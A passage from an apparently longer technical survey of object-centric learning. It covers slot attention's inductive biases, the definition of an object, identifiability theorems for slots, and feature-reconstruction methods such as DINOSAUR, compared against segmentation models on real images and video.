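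A model trained with 7 slots on scenes of up to six objects also segmented scenes of up to ten objects when the number of slots was raised to 11. Slots can be added without new weights because they all start from the same distribution.

These scores do not measure how well the vector in a slot describes its object. FG-ARI also cannot detect when a method spreads a plain background over all its slots, as slot attention typically did. More recent work often omits FG-ARI for such reasons. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that it ignores the background and is insensitive to the quality of outlines. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) add that it favours masks that lump things together. When they merged overlapping slots on a crowded synthetic test set, FG-ARI rose from 32.24 to 64.11, and they treated the jump as misleading. High scores on drawn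 scenes also did not settle how well the methods would do on photographs.

### Which assumptions do the work

Several inductive biases could explain slot attention's success: competition and symmetry among slots, a small vector for each slot, and a decoder that draws each slot separately.

Locatello and colleagues tested the role of competition directly by normalising the shares across locations instead of slots, changing nothing else. Performance fell significantly. Grouping similar features also achieves a lot with little learning in the slots themselves. When the team removed the GRU and the learned maps, the method became a version of soft k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and still scored 75.5% on CLEVR6, compared with 98.8% for the full method.

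Symmetry seems to matter less for the score. Giving each slot its own starting distribution lowered performance on the unsupervised task but slightly raised it on a supervised one. Slot MLP's poor results are weak evidence that symmetry matters, because that baseline lacks both symmetry and competition.

The best evidence on how the decoder and the size of the code affect object separation comes from GENESIS, a related model that encodes each component's mask and appearance separately. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, trained 90 models and varied the number of coordinates available for a component's appearance. With a decoder that copies the code across a grid, as slot attention's does, the model divided scenes into objects at every size from 1 to 256 coordinates. With a more powerful decoder, it succeeded only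 within a narrow range of small sizes. Beyond that range, it consistently put the whole image into one component, though it could still reconstruct the image well.

The difference came from how well each decoder could draw a whole scene from one vector. When trained in an ordinary VAE, the grid decoder never reached the target reconstruction error in 500,000 steps, even when the vector had 256 coordinates. The powerful decoder reached it in 8,000 steps or fewer. If one vector is enough to draw the entire scene, training gives the model no incentive to use several. Separating objects therefore depends largely on having a weak decoder or a small code.

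This does not explain why the division that is easiest to encode should follow objects instead of, say, vertical strips. Burgess and colleagues tested this by giving MONet's VAE fixed masks for pictures of a room containing up to three objects. Masks that matched the floor, sky, walls and objects gave much lower reconstruction error than a single mask covering everything. Masks taken from a different picture gave higher error than either. So a network with limited capacity reconstructs scenes better when it handles one coherent part at a time, and training can find those parts by reducing the error.

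Neither of these experiments used slot attention, but its decoder is similar enough to theirs to make the results relevant. Both used simple images. Engelcke and colleagues suggest that a limited code is sufficient when the parts of a scene are about equally complex, but they doubt that it is sufficient for a real room, where the walls may be plain and the furniture intricate. A patterned sofa there could take up several slots.

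Colour also helps slot attention separate objects. It scored 69.4% on a version of Multi-dSprites with only white shapes on black, but 98.5% on grey versions of the CLEVR6 scenes, which still have shading. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still describe slot attention models as overly sensitive to low-level features and poor at capturing outlines and shapes.

### Hard cases

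Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that slot attention has no notion of objects as such. It may group pixels by object, colour or region, depending on the task it is trained for. A test on drawn cubes can hide this, because each cube is one object, one colour and one region. Proofs that slots match objects therefore need a mathematical definition of an object, but philosophers, linguists and psychologists have not agreed on what an object is.

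Greff and colleagues propose a practical definition of an object as a part of the input whose parts predict one another well but are of little use for predicting the surroundings. Perception then divides the world at "borders of predictability". If a tree hides half of a balloon, a viewer can guess the hidden half from the visible half. If a cloud hides the whole balloon, the surrounding forest gives no clue that the balloon is there. What counts as an object under this test depends on what a person wants to do and what data a learner has seen.

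What counts as an object depends on the purpose. Greff and colleagues give the example of a stack of chairs. Someone carrying it to another room should treat it as one object, someone counting chairs should treat each chair as one, and someone repairing a chair may need to think about its legs. The same is true of a stack of blocks. Slot attention as trained in 2020 had no input for the purpose, so its training data and number of slots determined how finely it divided a scene. If every training picture showed the same five blocks in the same order, any one block would be enough to predict the other four, and a single slot could hold the whole stack.

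In a photograph, a hand passes the test as one object, since you can predict a lot about the other fingers from the colour and position of one. In a film of a pianist, the fingers move separately enough to count as five objects. These two divisions are nested, because fingers are parts of a hand. Other divisions are not nested. Greff and colleagues mention a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither division fits inside the other.

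A ball's shadow is highly predictable from the ball and the lamp, so a test based on predictability groups the shadow with the ball. On CLEVR, IODINE's slots contained each object together with its shadow, and MONet's contained some of the shadows. A person asked to pick up the ball would not count the shadow as part of it. If the true masks treat shadows as background, including them in object slots lowers mBO but leaves FG-ARI unchanged.

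The people in a crowd move largely independently, which suggests giving each person a slot. A model with seven slots can't do this for two hundred people, so its slots would have to hold groups or regions. Ouyang and colleagues show that the scores of leading methods on photographs vary widely with the preset number of slots. People have a similar limit, since estimates of human working memory range from about three to nine objects, and they too may see a distant crowd as one thing.

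A river has no clear edge where it meets the sea, and water poured into two glasses becomes two things, though no part of it was an object before. Water resembles the walls and floors that these methods treat as background. Burgess and colleagues had labelled the sky and two walls in the room pictures as separate elements, but MONet put them all in one slot and the floor in another. Slot attention usually doesn't give the background its own slot. Of five copies trained with 11 slots on CLEVR6, only one learned to do so. The other four would probably have spread a lake behind the objects across every slot.

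## When slots provably match objects

Slot attention usually gives each object in a picture its own slot, although its training objective has no term for objects. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) published what they believe is the first proof that unsupervised training can recover objects. In their model, a scene contains $K$ objects, each described by $M$ latent variables, such as colour, size and position. These $M$ variables form the object's true slot. The generator $f$ turns the $K$ true slots into a picture. It is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the picture determines every latent variable.

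### Two conditions on the generator

The first condition, compositionality, is that in any scene each pixel depends on at most one slot. Let $I_k(\mathbf{z})$ be the set of pixels that change when slot $k$ changes slightly:

$$I_k(\mathbf{z}) = \left\{ n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial \mathbf{z}_k}(\mathbf{z}) \neq 0 \right\}.$$

The generator is compositional if $I_j(\mathbf{z})$ and $I_k(\mathbf{z})$ never overlap for any two different slots $j$ and $k$. A slot's pixels can differ from one scene to the next, so a ball can move anywhere in the frame. The sparsity conditions for nonlinear ICA did not allow this, because they fixed which factors affect which pixels.

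A compositional generator could still draw two objects from one slot. The second condition, irreducibility, rules this out by requiring all parts of an object to share information. Brady and colleagues measure information by the rank of the Jacobian. For a set of pixels $S$, the rank $r(S)$ counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change when the latent variables change. Two sets of pixels share no information if their ranks add up, and an object is irreducible if, for every division of its pixels into two groups,

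$$r(S_1 \cup S_2) < r(S_1) + r(S_2).$$

Take a ball whose only properties are brightness and size, and look at three of its pixels. One lies in the middle of the ball. The other two lie on the rim, where the ball covers 80% of one and 30% of the other. The Jacobian might be:

| Pixel | Effect of brightness | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Rim, 80% covered | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rim, 30% covered | 0.3 | 1 |

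No row is a multiple of another, so a single pixel has rank 1 and any two have rank 2. All three together still have rank 2, because the ball has only two properties. Any division into two groups puts one pixel in one group and two in the other. The groups' ranks then add up to 3, which is more than the rank of all three pixels together, so the ball is irreducible. If the slot instead drew two separate dots, each with its own brightness, each dot would have rank 1 and the two together would have rank 2, so the slot would contain two objects.

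What counts as a single object depends on which properties vary. A pianist's fingers move separately but share a skin colour, so the hand is one irreducible object if skin colour varies between scenes, and each finger is a separate object if it doesn't.

### The theorem and a counted proof

Suppose that the true generator is compositional and irreducible. Suppose also that a learner's encoder is smooth and invertible, and that its decoder, the encoder's inverse, is compositional. Brady and colleagues prove that each learned slot then corresponds to exactly one true slot:

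$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_j = h_k(\mathbf{z}_k),$$

where $h_k$ is a smooth, invertible function. They call this slot identifiability. It leaves open the order of the slots and the way each slot encodes its object's properties.

Consider two balls, A and B, each with a brightness, a size and the three pixels in the table. The learner has two slots of two numbers each. The proof uses two facts about rank:

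- The rank of a set of pixels is the same for the true variables and the learned ones, because each set of variables smoothly determines the other.
- Pixels that depend on only one learned slot have a rank of at most 2, because the slot contains two numbers.

Suppose the first learned slot affects pixels from both balls. If it affects all three of A's pixels, those pixels have rank 2, and a pixel from B raises the rank to 3 because it depends on different true variables. But the learner's decoder is compositional, so all these pixels depend on the first slot alone, and their rank can be at most 2.

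If the first slot affects only some of A's pixels, the second slot must draw the rest. By irreducibility, the ranks of these two groups of pixels add up to 3. The groups depend on different slots in the learned decoder, so they share no information, and A's pixels must have rank 3 in total. But A has only two properties, so its pixels have rank 2. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no learned slot can affect pixels from both balls.

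This shows that slots match objects within each scene. The matching must also be the same in every scene, because if the first slot held object A in one scene and object B in another, it would have to switch abruptly somewhere between the two scenes, and a smooth function cannot do that.

The argument depends on a tight limit on slot capacity. If each learned slot held three numbers, a rank of 3 in the first case would not be a contradiction.

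### Objects that go together

The theorem needs every combination of latent values to be possible, but some combinations can be far more common than others. Brady and colleagues argue against defining objects by statistical independence, because a coffee cup and a table are separate objects even though the presence of a cup makes a table more likely. Their conditions concern how pixels respond to changes within a single scene, so they do not depend on how often cups and tables occur together.

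If a rival generator from the 2019 impossibility theorem mixes the properties of two balls, a pixel on either ball depends on both of the generator's slots, which compositionality rules out. This is true even when the objects are statistically dependent, whereas the 2019 theorem assumed independent factors.

### Testing the prediction

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder is from compositional. For each pixel, their compositional contrast multiplies the sizes of its responses to two different slots, and sums these products over all pairs of slots and all pixels:

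$$C = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial \mathbf{z}_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial \mathbf{z}_j} \right\rVert.$$

The contrast is zero only if the decoder is compositional. Under the theorem's assumptions, an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error and zero contrast must recover the true slots.

They first trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots of three variables each. A small random network turned each slot into 20 numbers, and the observation was these outputs placed side by side. Models with low error and low contrast recovered the slots, while those with high contrast did worse. The trend was similar when the slots were statistically dependent. However, each observed number always came from the same slot, so these data did not test the harder case of objects that move across pixels.

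The team then trained slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on pictures of two to four coloured shapes. They scored each model by how well the best-matching learned slot predicted each object's properties, minus how well a learned slot predicted another object's properties. The score generally rose as reconstruction error and contrast fell. Contrast tended to fall during training although no model optimised it directly, which suggests that these architectures already favour compositional decoders. The results are encouraging, but they show a correlation across only three kinds of model on one simple data set.

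In all three kinds of model, slots also stored information about objects other than their own. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, although an object had only five properties, and Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder ignores the extra numbers. A model's masks can therefore separate objects cleanly while its slot vectors still mix them, and a person reading one slot could mistake information about another object for a property of the slot's own object.

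### Letting objects share pixels

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect the same pixel, provided that their contributions add up:

$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(\mathbf{z}_B),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_B$ is one object's block of latent variables. Two overlapping patches of lamplight on a dark wall behave in this way. The team proves that an additive autoencoder with perfect reconstruction recovers the blocks, up to their order and an invertible change within each. The objects can be dependent, and some combinations can be missing from the data.

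In place of irreducibility, the theorem requires each object's contribution to be sufficiently nonlinear. To see why, suppose that a pixel is $g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2)$ and that a learner stores the rotated variables $a = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 x}{\partial a\, \partial b} = \frac{g_1''(z_1) - g_2''(z_2)}{2}.$$

An additive decoder needs this to be zero at every pixel. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are straight lines at every pixel, it is always zero, and the learner cannot detect the rotation. If some pixel's value is a curved function of $z_1$ but not of $z_2$, an additive decoder cannot reproduce the images from the rotated code.

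### New combinations of familiar objects

Additivity also lets a decoder draw scenes unlike any in its training data. Lachapelle and colleagues use two balls that are never both high in the training pictures. Write $f(\text{high}, \text{low})$ for the picture with only the first ball high. In an additive decoder,

$$f(\text{high}, \text{high}) = f(\text{high}, \text{low}) + f(\text{low}, \text{high}) - f(\text{low}, \text{low}),$$

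so three familiar pictures determine the missing one.

The encoder may still fail on the new picture, because training never required it to encode one like it. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, add a second training loss to fix this. It takes slots from two training images, recombines them, decodes the result into a new image and encodes that image again. The loss is the difference between the slots before and after. If the true generator satisfies the 2023 conditions, the training data include every state of each object, and the decoder is additive and compositional, the team proves that an autoencoder with zero reconstruction and recombination loss recovers the slots for every combination. (The proof also needs the set of training combinations to have no gaps or dents.)

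In one experiment, slot attention was trained on pictures of two shapes whose properties rose and fell roughly together. Its slots predicted the true properties with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on familiar combinations but 0.81 on new ones. An additive decoder alone raised the score on new combinations to 0.83, adding the extra loss raised it to 0.92, and using fixed instead of random starting slots raised it to 0.94. Object-centric models therefore do not automatically handle new combinations, even in pictures this simple. Recombining slots could also cause trouble in realistic scenes, for example by putting two backgrounds into one picture.

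### Interaction asymmetry

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, treat these theorems as cases of one principle, that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Nobody can move the front half of a car without moving the back half and still have a car, but the street stays the same when the car drives away. The order of an interaction measures its complexity:

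| Highest order between slots | What two slots can do to a pixel | Example | Where the case first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only one affects it in a given scene | $x = g(z_1)$ | Brady and colleagues (2023) |
| 1 | their effects add | $x = g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2)$ | Lachapelle and colleagues |
| 2 | their effects can also multiply | $x = g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2) + c\,z_1 z_2$ | Brady and colleagues (2024) |

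The result requires that interactions between slots have order at most $n$, and that any division of one slot's variables into two groups leaves an interaction of order $n+1$ between the groups. A learner that split an object across two slots would then need an interaction of order $n+1$ between them, but its decoder allows only order $n$. The proof needs other technical conditions, including that the asymmetry survives any linear remixing of the variables within a slot. It covers $n$ up to 2, and the team conjectures that the result extends to higher orders.

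Computing such derivatives for images takes too much computation, so the team approximated the conditions in a transformer, a general-purpose network whose attention weights determine which slots each pixel draws on. For each pixel, they penalised the product of the weights on every pair of slots. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, and weights of 1 and 0 give zero. They also used a VAE's KL penalty to limit capacity. In the table, J-ARI is the adjusted Rand index when each pixel is assigned to the slot that affects it most, and JIS is 100 when only one slot affects each pixel. Both are percentages averaged over three seeds.

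| Model | Sprites, J-ARI | Sprites, JIS | CLEVR6, J-ARI | CLEVR6, JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention with a grid decoder | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, attention penalty | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, KL penalty | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

A general network with both penalties separated objects about as well as slot attention. But most of the gain came from limiting capacity, and the attention penalty alone worsened the results on CLEVR6.

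### Properties within a slot

Slot identifiability does not require separating an object's properties, so a slot that mixes a ball's brightness and size still counts as a perfect recovery. Interaction asymmetry can separate properties if each has its own slot, but each property must interact with itself in a more complex way than with any other. A ball's brightness does not meet this condition. The value of a rim pixel is the brightness times the fraction of the pixel the ball covers, so brightness and size have at least a second-order interaction. Brightness has only a first-order interaction with itself, because doubling it doubles the pixel's value.

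*LinSlot* (2026) addresses the properties directly. It assumes that a slot's vector is a sum of piecewise affine functions, one for each property, plus Gaussian noise, and that each property follows a mixture of Gaussians. Using a 2022 theorem, it argues that the properties are then identifiable up to reordering, rescaling and shifting. This result is strong, but it requires the properties to be independent of one another, which the theorems about whole objects do not. The mixtures are also needed, because with single Gaussians and linear functions the properties could again be rotated undetectably.

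In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) also make an assumption about the slots' distribution, namely that the slots, pooled over the whole data set, follow a mixture distribution. They prove that this identifies the slots up to a defined set of equivalent solutions, and they checked the result on two-dimensional data and on images. Brady and colleagues (2024) point out that such assumptions cannot guarantee that a model will handle new combinations, because they do not constrain the generator outside the training data.

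### Occlusion, transparency, reflections and shadows

When one ball partly covers another, most pixels still show only one ball, but the pixels on the border between them blend both colours and so depend on both slots. A perfectly sharp border would avoid the blend, but a pixel there would then jump from one colour to the other as the balls moved, and the theorems require smooth generators. Additive decoders also fail when objects overlap. If two white balls with pixel value 1 overlap on a black background, the decoder gives the overlap a value of 2. Slot attention's masks avoid this by making the slots share each pixel, but the sharing breaks additivity. Wiedemer and colleagues left occluded scenes out of their data, whereas the shapes in the 2023 experiments did sometimes overlap. Complete occlusion also breaks invertibility.

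Transparency breaks compositionality because a pixel seen through tinted glass depends on both the glass and the object behind it. Additive decoders can still cover some cases. When light passes through two sheets of tinted glass, the fractions they transmit multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorem still applies after a known, invertible transformation of this kind.

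A reflection makes part of one object depend on the colour and position of another. Slot attention has a high JIS on CLEVR6, but its grid decoder does not reproduce the reflections in that dataset. The transformer with both penalties reproduces them, and its lower JIS is partly due to real interactions between the objects. The second-order theorem may not cover these reflections, because it allows only products of two variables, and a reflection's position and shape can depend on both objects in more complicated ways.

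If the floor never changes, a shadow on it depends only on the object that casts it, so under the theorem the shadow belongs to that object's slot. If the floor's colour varies and has its own slot, the shadowed pixels depend on both slots and compositionality fails. A shadow that falls on another object causes the same problem.

Even a scene with none of these effects can fall outside the theorems. If two slots share one format and one decoder, as in slot attention, swapping their contents leaves the picture unchanged. One cannot tell from the picture which slot held which ball, so the generator is not invertible. In 2023, Brady and colleagues expected that the proof could be adapted to interchangeable slots, but left this to later work.

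## Slots on real images and video

Most experiments behind the slot theorems used synthetic images of plain-coloured shapes. The first slot methods did badly on photographs, which contain textured objects, uneven light and clutter. In 2021, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht built ClevrTex, a set of rendered scenes with rich textures, and found that models that had separated plain cubes and spheres failed on it. Yang and Yang reported the same failure on real photographs in 2022.

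### Why colour wins

Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* that the training target is at fault, because a model trained to reproduce pixels learns mainly about colour and texture and less about what the objects are.

Suppose a photograph shows a shirt with black and white stripes against a white wall, and the shirt and the wall each fill half of it. Black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels 1. Each of two slots can store one value and a mask. If the slots divide the picture by colour, one takes the black stripes and the other takes everything white, and the reconstruction is perfect. If they divide it by object, the best single value for the shirt is a grey of 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 over half the picture, or 0.125 on average, so training favours the division by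 colour.

Real slots store more than one value, and a strong enough decoder could reconstruct the stripes. But Engelcke and colleagues found that models with strong decoders tend to put the whole scene into one component. A decoder weak enough to force the slots to divide a scene may therefore be too weak to reconstruct a textured object.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

In 2023, Seitzer and colleagues introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps slot attention but changes what it reconstructs. It uses DINO, a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on images without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a feature vector for each patch. DINO's training rewards it for giving matching outputs for different crops and altered versions of the same photograph, and patches of the same object tend to end up with similar features. DINOSAUR's slots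 have to reproduce these features instead of the pixels. With $N$ patches, $d$ numbers per feature vector, and $\mathbf{h}$ for all the features together, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N d}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{Decoder}(\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_K) \rVert^2.$$

In the example, suppose that every patch of the shirt has the feature $(1, 0)$, whatever its colour, and every patch of the wall has $(0, 1)$. Dividing by object now gives no error. If the slots divide by colour, the slot for white patches has to cover both the wall and the white stripes. Its best single value is $(0.33, 0.67)$, and the squared error averages 0.33 per patch over the picture. The lower error now comes from dividing by object instead of by colour, although slot attention is the same.

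The scores below are instance-level mBO percentages, which measure how well the best-fitting mask overlaps each object. PASCAL VOC photographs show one or a few prominent objects, and COCO photographs are more crowded. MOVi-C has computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 scanned objects on detailed backgrounds.

| Method | What it adds | VOC | COCO | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention (2020) | reconstructs pixels | 24.6 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
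| DINOSAUR (2023) | reconstructs DINO features | 44.0 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| SPOT (2024) | a trained model's masks guide a second model | 48.1 | 34.7 | 47.0 |
| SPOT with MUFASA (2026) | slots from four layers of DINO | 51.3 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| QASA (2026) | a number of slots that varies by image | 49.7 | 36.7 | 46.9 |

The first four rows come from *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) and the last from Ouyang and colleagues. The last row is not perfectly comparable with the others, because Bock and colleagues take each score from the better of two sets of masks, while Ouyang and colleagues always use the masks from slot attention.

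Changing the target brought the largest gain, and progress has since been slower, especially on COCO. An mBO of 36.7% is still low. A mask that contains a whole object and has an overlap score of 36.7% is about 2.7 times as large as the object. Part of the problem is resolution, because these methods assign whole patches to slots and then enlarge the result to the size of the image.

### Keeping a slot on its object in video

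In video, a slot must also stay with the same object from frame to frame. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes how SAVi and SAVi++ use motion and depth to do this. Optical flow records how far each pixel moves between frames. It gives the parts of a moving car similar values even if the doors and tyres differ in colour, but it is less helpful for a parked car.

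VideoSAUR combines DINOSAUR's approach with a loss based on how similar features are across time. SlotContrast (2025) adds a loss that compares slots directly and is low when each slot resembles its counterpart in the next frame more than it resembles other slots. If slot 2 holds a dog in one frame and a bicycle in the next, the loss is high.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares SlotContrast and VideoSAUR on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. SlotContrast assigned the agent, the block and the goal one slot each, while VideoSAUR split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. This difference matters for planning with slots, but results from one simple scene do not show how the two methods would rank on street video.

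### Whether a pretrained system is still unsupervised

DINO's training used no labels for objects or their properties, so DINOSAUR counts as unsupervised in the sense used so far. However, people chose the photographs DINO learned from, and people usually photograph objects. They also chose which alterations to an image should leave DINO's outputs unchanged. These choices are inductive biases that carry a good deal of information about what people regard as an object.

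Other pretrained models bring in more human supervision through text. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so its features depend on human descriptions. SlotDiffusion reconstructs features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator also trained with text.

Information from labels can also enter through a method's settings. The MUFASA experiments used 6 slots for VOC, 7 for COCO and 11 for MOVi-C, and choosing such numbers sensibly requires knowing roughly how many objects the images contain. QASA chooses the number of slots for each image, but Ouyang and colleagues set its upper limit to the largest number of labelled masks in any image, plus one for the background. For VOC, they ignored one unusually crowded image. They found that the exact limit mattered little on the MOVi data sets, so it is a much weaker hint than a fixed number of slots.

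Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, see no reason to keep the field strictly unsupervised. They point out that infants learn from motion and depth as well as still images. That is a good argument for SAVi's approach, but a weaker one for human-drawn masks, which infants do not receive.

### Failures that persist

**Too many or too few slots.** When Ouyang and colleagues gave their model 33 slots for every COCO photograph and used all of them in training, instance mBO was only 25.5%. QASA selects slots by how cleanly they divide the patches. If $A_{t,i}$ is slot $i$'s share of patch $t$, the slot's quality is

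$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_{t \text{ won by } i} A_{t,i}}{\sum_{t} A_{t,i}}.$$

A slot that wins ten patches with a share of 0.9 each, and has a share of 0.1 in twenty patches won by others, scores $9/(9+2) = 0.82$. A slot that wins no patches scores 0. The model accepts slots in descending order of score until they cover most of the image, skipping any that mainly repeat what it has already accepted. This raised mBO to 36.7%.

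**One object in several slots.** Competition between slots discourages overlap but never combines two slots that share an object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues measure how much two slots overlap. Let $p_n$ and $q_n$ be the two slots' shares of patch $n$, $T_p$ and $T_q$ the sums of these shares over all patches, and $I$ the sum of the products $p_n q_n$. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{I}{T_p + T_q - I}.$$

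If two slots each take half of every patch on a dog and nothing elsewhere, the overlap is $0.25/0.75$, or one third, which is the highest possible value because two slots' shares of a patch cannot add up to more than 1. When the overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the training data, the method replaces the two slots with their weighted average and adds their masks together.

Merging slots in a trained DINOSAUR model raised instance mBO on VOC from 44.0% to 46.0%, and merging them during training raised it to 47.8%. Switching off the surplus slots instead left the class-level score almost unchanged, so the gain came from combining their contents. SPOT with merging reached 49.5% on MOVi-C, slightly above MUFASA.

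Editing a scene through its slots shows the effect. On ClevrTex images, deleting one slot of a SlotDiffusion model left part of the object behind, because other slots held the rest. After merging, deleting the slot removed the whole object. In SlotDiffusion, merging raised the score that matches masks to objects one to one from 57.2% to 64.5%, but lowered mBO from 61.5% to 60.5%.

Bock and colleagues found that their slots, like those of earlier methods, tend to group objects of the same category in one slot, such as several people in one photograph. This helps explain why SPOT with MUFASA scores 45.5% on COCO when the true masks cover whole categories, but only 34.8% when they cover individual objects. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) describes an extreme case, SlotMIM, which assigns each patch to one of 512 prototypes shared by all images, so two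 dogs in a picture fall under one prototype.

**Parts and background.** Plain reconstruction does not favour the foreground over the background, and Sheng and colleagues show examples of methods splitting both backgrounds and objects into pieces. They instead use two slots to separate foreground from background, then divide only the foreground. They identify the foreground slot by assuming that it covers fewer than two of the image's four corners. This rule suits a centred portrait much better than a close-up, where the face may cover two or more corners.

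DINOSAUR's score on VOC had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across random seeds. This is small next to the 19-point gap between DINOSAUR and slot attention, and seeds matter much less here than they did for VAEs, but it is large compared with the differences between recent methods. On MOVi-C, DINOSAUR with merging averaged 48.4% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three seeds, so its 1.5-point lead over QASA is weak evidence that it is better.

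### Levels of description

*HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains three slot attention modules on the same features, so that one model describes a scene at three levels of detail. On COCO, one module uses two slots to separate foreground from background, another uses six to represent categories, and the third uses eleven to represent individual objects. An extra loss encourages each fine slot to resemble one of the coarser ones.

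Madan and colleagues use labelled masks for 10% of the training images because they argue that a hierarchy of categories cannot emerge without supervision. They say the appearance of two cars does not reveal that people classify them as vehicles. This is plausible for category names but does not apply to parts and wholes, which often move together or apart.

HSA's adjusted Rand index on COCO was 69.0% for foreground and background, 55.2% for categories and 47.1% for individual objects. Madan and colleagues report gains of 41.5, 14.6 and 10.4 points over SPOT trained without labels. When SPOT also received the 10% of labels that HSA used, it scored 52.2% on foreground and background, which cuts the first gain to 16.8 points. The labelled baselines may also have been poorly tuned. On VOC, adding labels lowered SPOT's foreground and background score from 58.5% to 12.4%, which is hard to explain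 if the training worked properly.

### Whether segmentation models have met the goal

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that ordinary segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. They compare slot methods with two models trained on masks. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) was trained on 151,000 images and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on 11 million, and neither was trained on the MOVi data sets. The scores are percentages. MOVi-E is like MOVi-C but has 11 to 23 objects per scene.

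| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

DINOSAUR scores about 8 points lower on MOVi-C here than in the earlier table because this version trained on COCO photographs and had to transfer to new scenes. The two figures come from different experiments, however. Didolkar and colleagues (2025) introduced FT-Dinosaur, which adjusts the pretrained encoder during training. They tested transfer across eight synthetic and real-world data sets and found that training on varied real photographs helped. The segmentation models' masks still fit objects much better than any slot method's do.

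Rubinstein and colleagues built a classifier called OCCAM to show how much good masks can help classification. It cuts each object out of a picture, places it on a grey background and gives it to CLIP. This is meant to keep CLIP from relying on an object's surroundings to classify it. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with HQES masks. On ImageNet-9, another such test, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2%.

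These gains depend on knowing which mask holds the relevant object. OCCAM achieved them by choosing the mask for which CLIP gave the correct answer the highest probability, so it needed the answer in advance. With a selection rule that could work in practice, it scored 86.8% on Waterbirds, and its ImageNet-9 score fell to 88.6%, below that of CLIP without masks. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right object remains a challenge.

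A common reply is that segmentation is not representation. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) explains that segmentation only divides an image into masks, while object-centric learning also encodes each object separately. OCCAM shows that encoding the objects can be easy, since any image encoder can process a cut-out object. But good masks do not guarantee good object vectors. In *Beyond the Encoder*, Pistos and Papież (2026) adapted SAM2, a successor to SAM, to outline tumours in medical scans. The vector of 256 numbers that SAM2 computes for each object it segments also helped to predict the type of cancer, although the model was not trained to predict it. However, different ways of preparing the scans changed how much the vectors revealed about the cancer, even when the outlines were about equally accurate.

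*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) reports cases in which a model answered a question about a picture correctly but used the wrong slot. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well slots describe their objects by predicting each object's category and position from its slot. For COCO photographs, a small network named the category correctly 59.6% of the time with QASA's slots and 47.1% with DINOSAUR's. Mamaghan and colleagues (2025) compared slots with features from large pretrained models by training more than 600 question-answering models, and concluded that combining the two approaches was promising.

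Rubinstein and colleagues are therefore right that someone who needs masks and is willing to use labelled training data should not start with slot attention. Their result leaves open whether a learner could find objects without labels. The best slot methods find roughly the right regions in photographs but seldom the right outlines.

### Binding without slots

Li and colleagues tested whether a vision transformer already represents which patches belong together, without any slots. They froze the network and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on pairs of patches from labelled photographs. Given the feature vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches, the most successful probe computes

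$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b),$$

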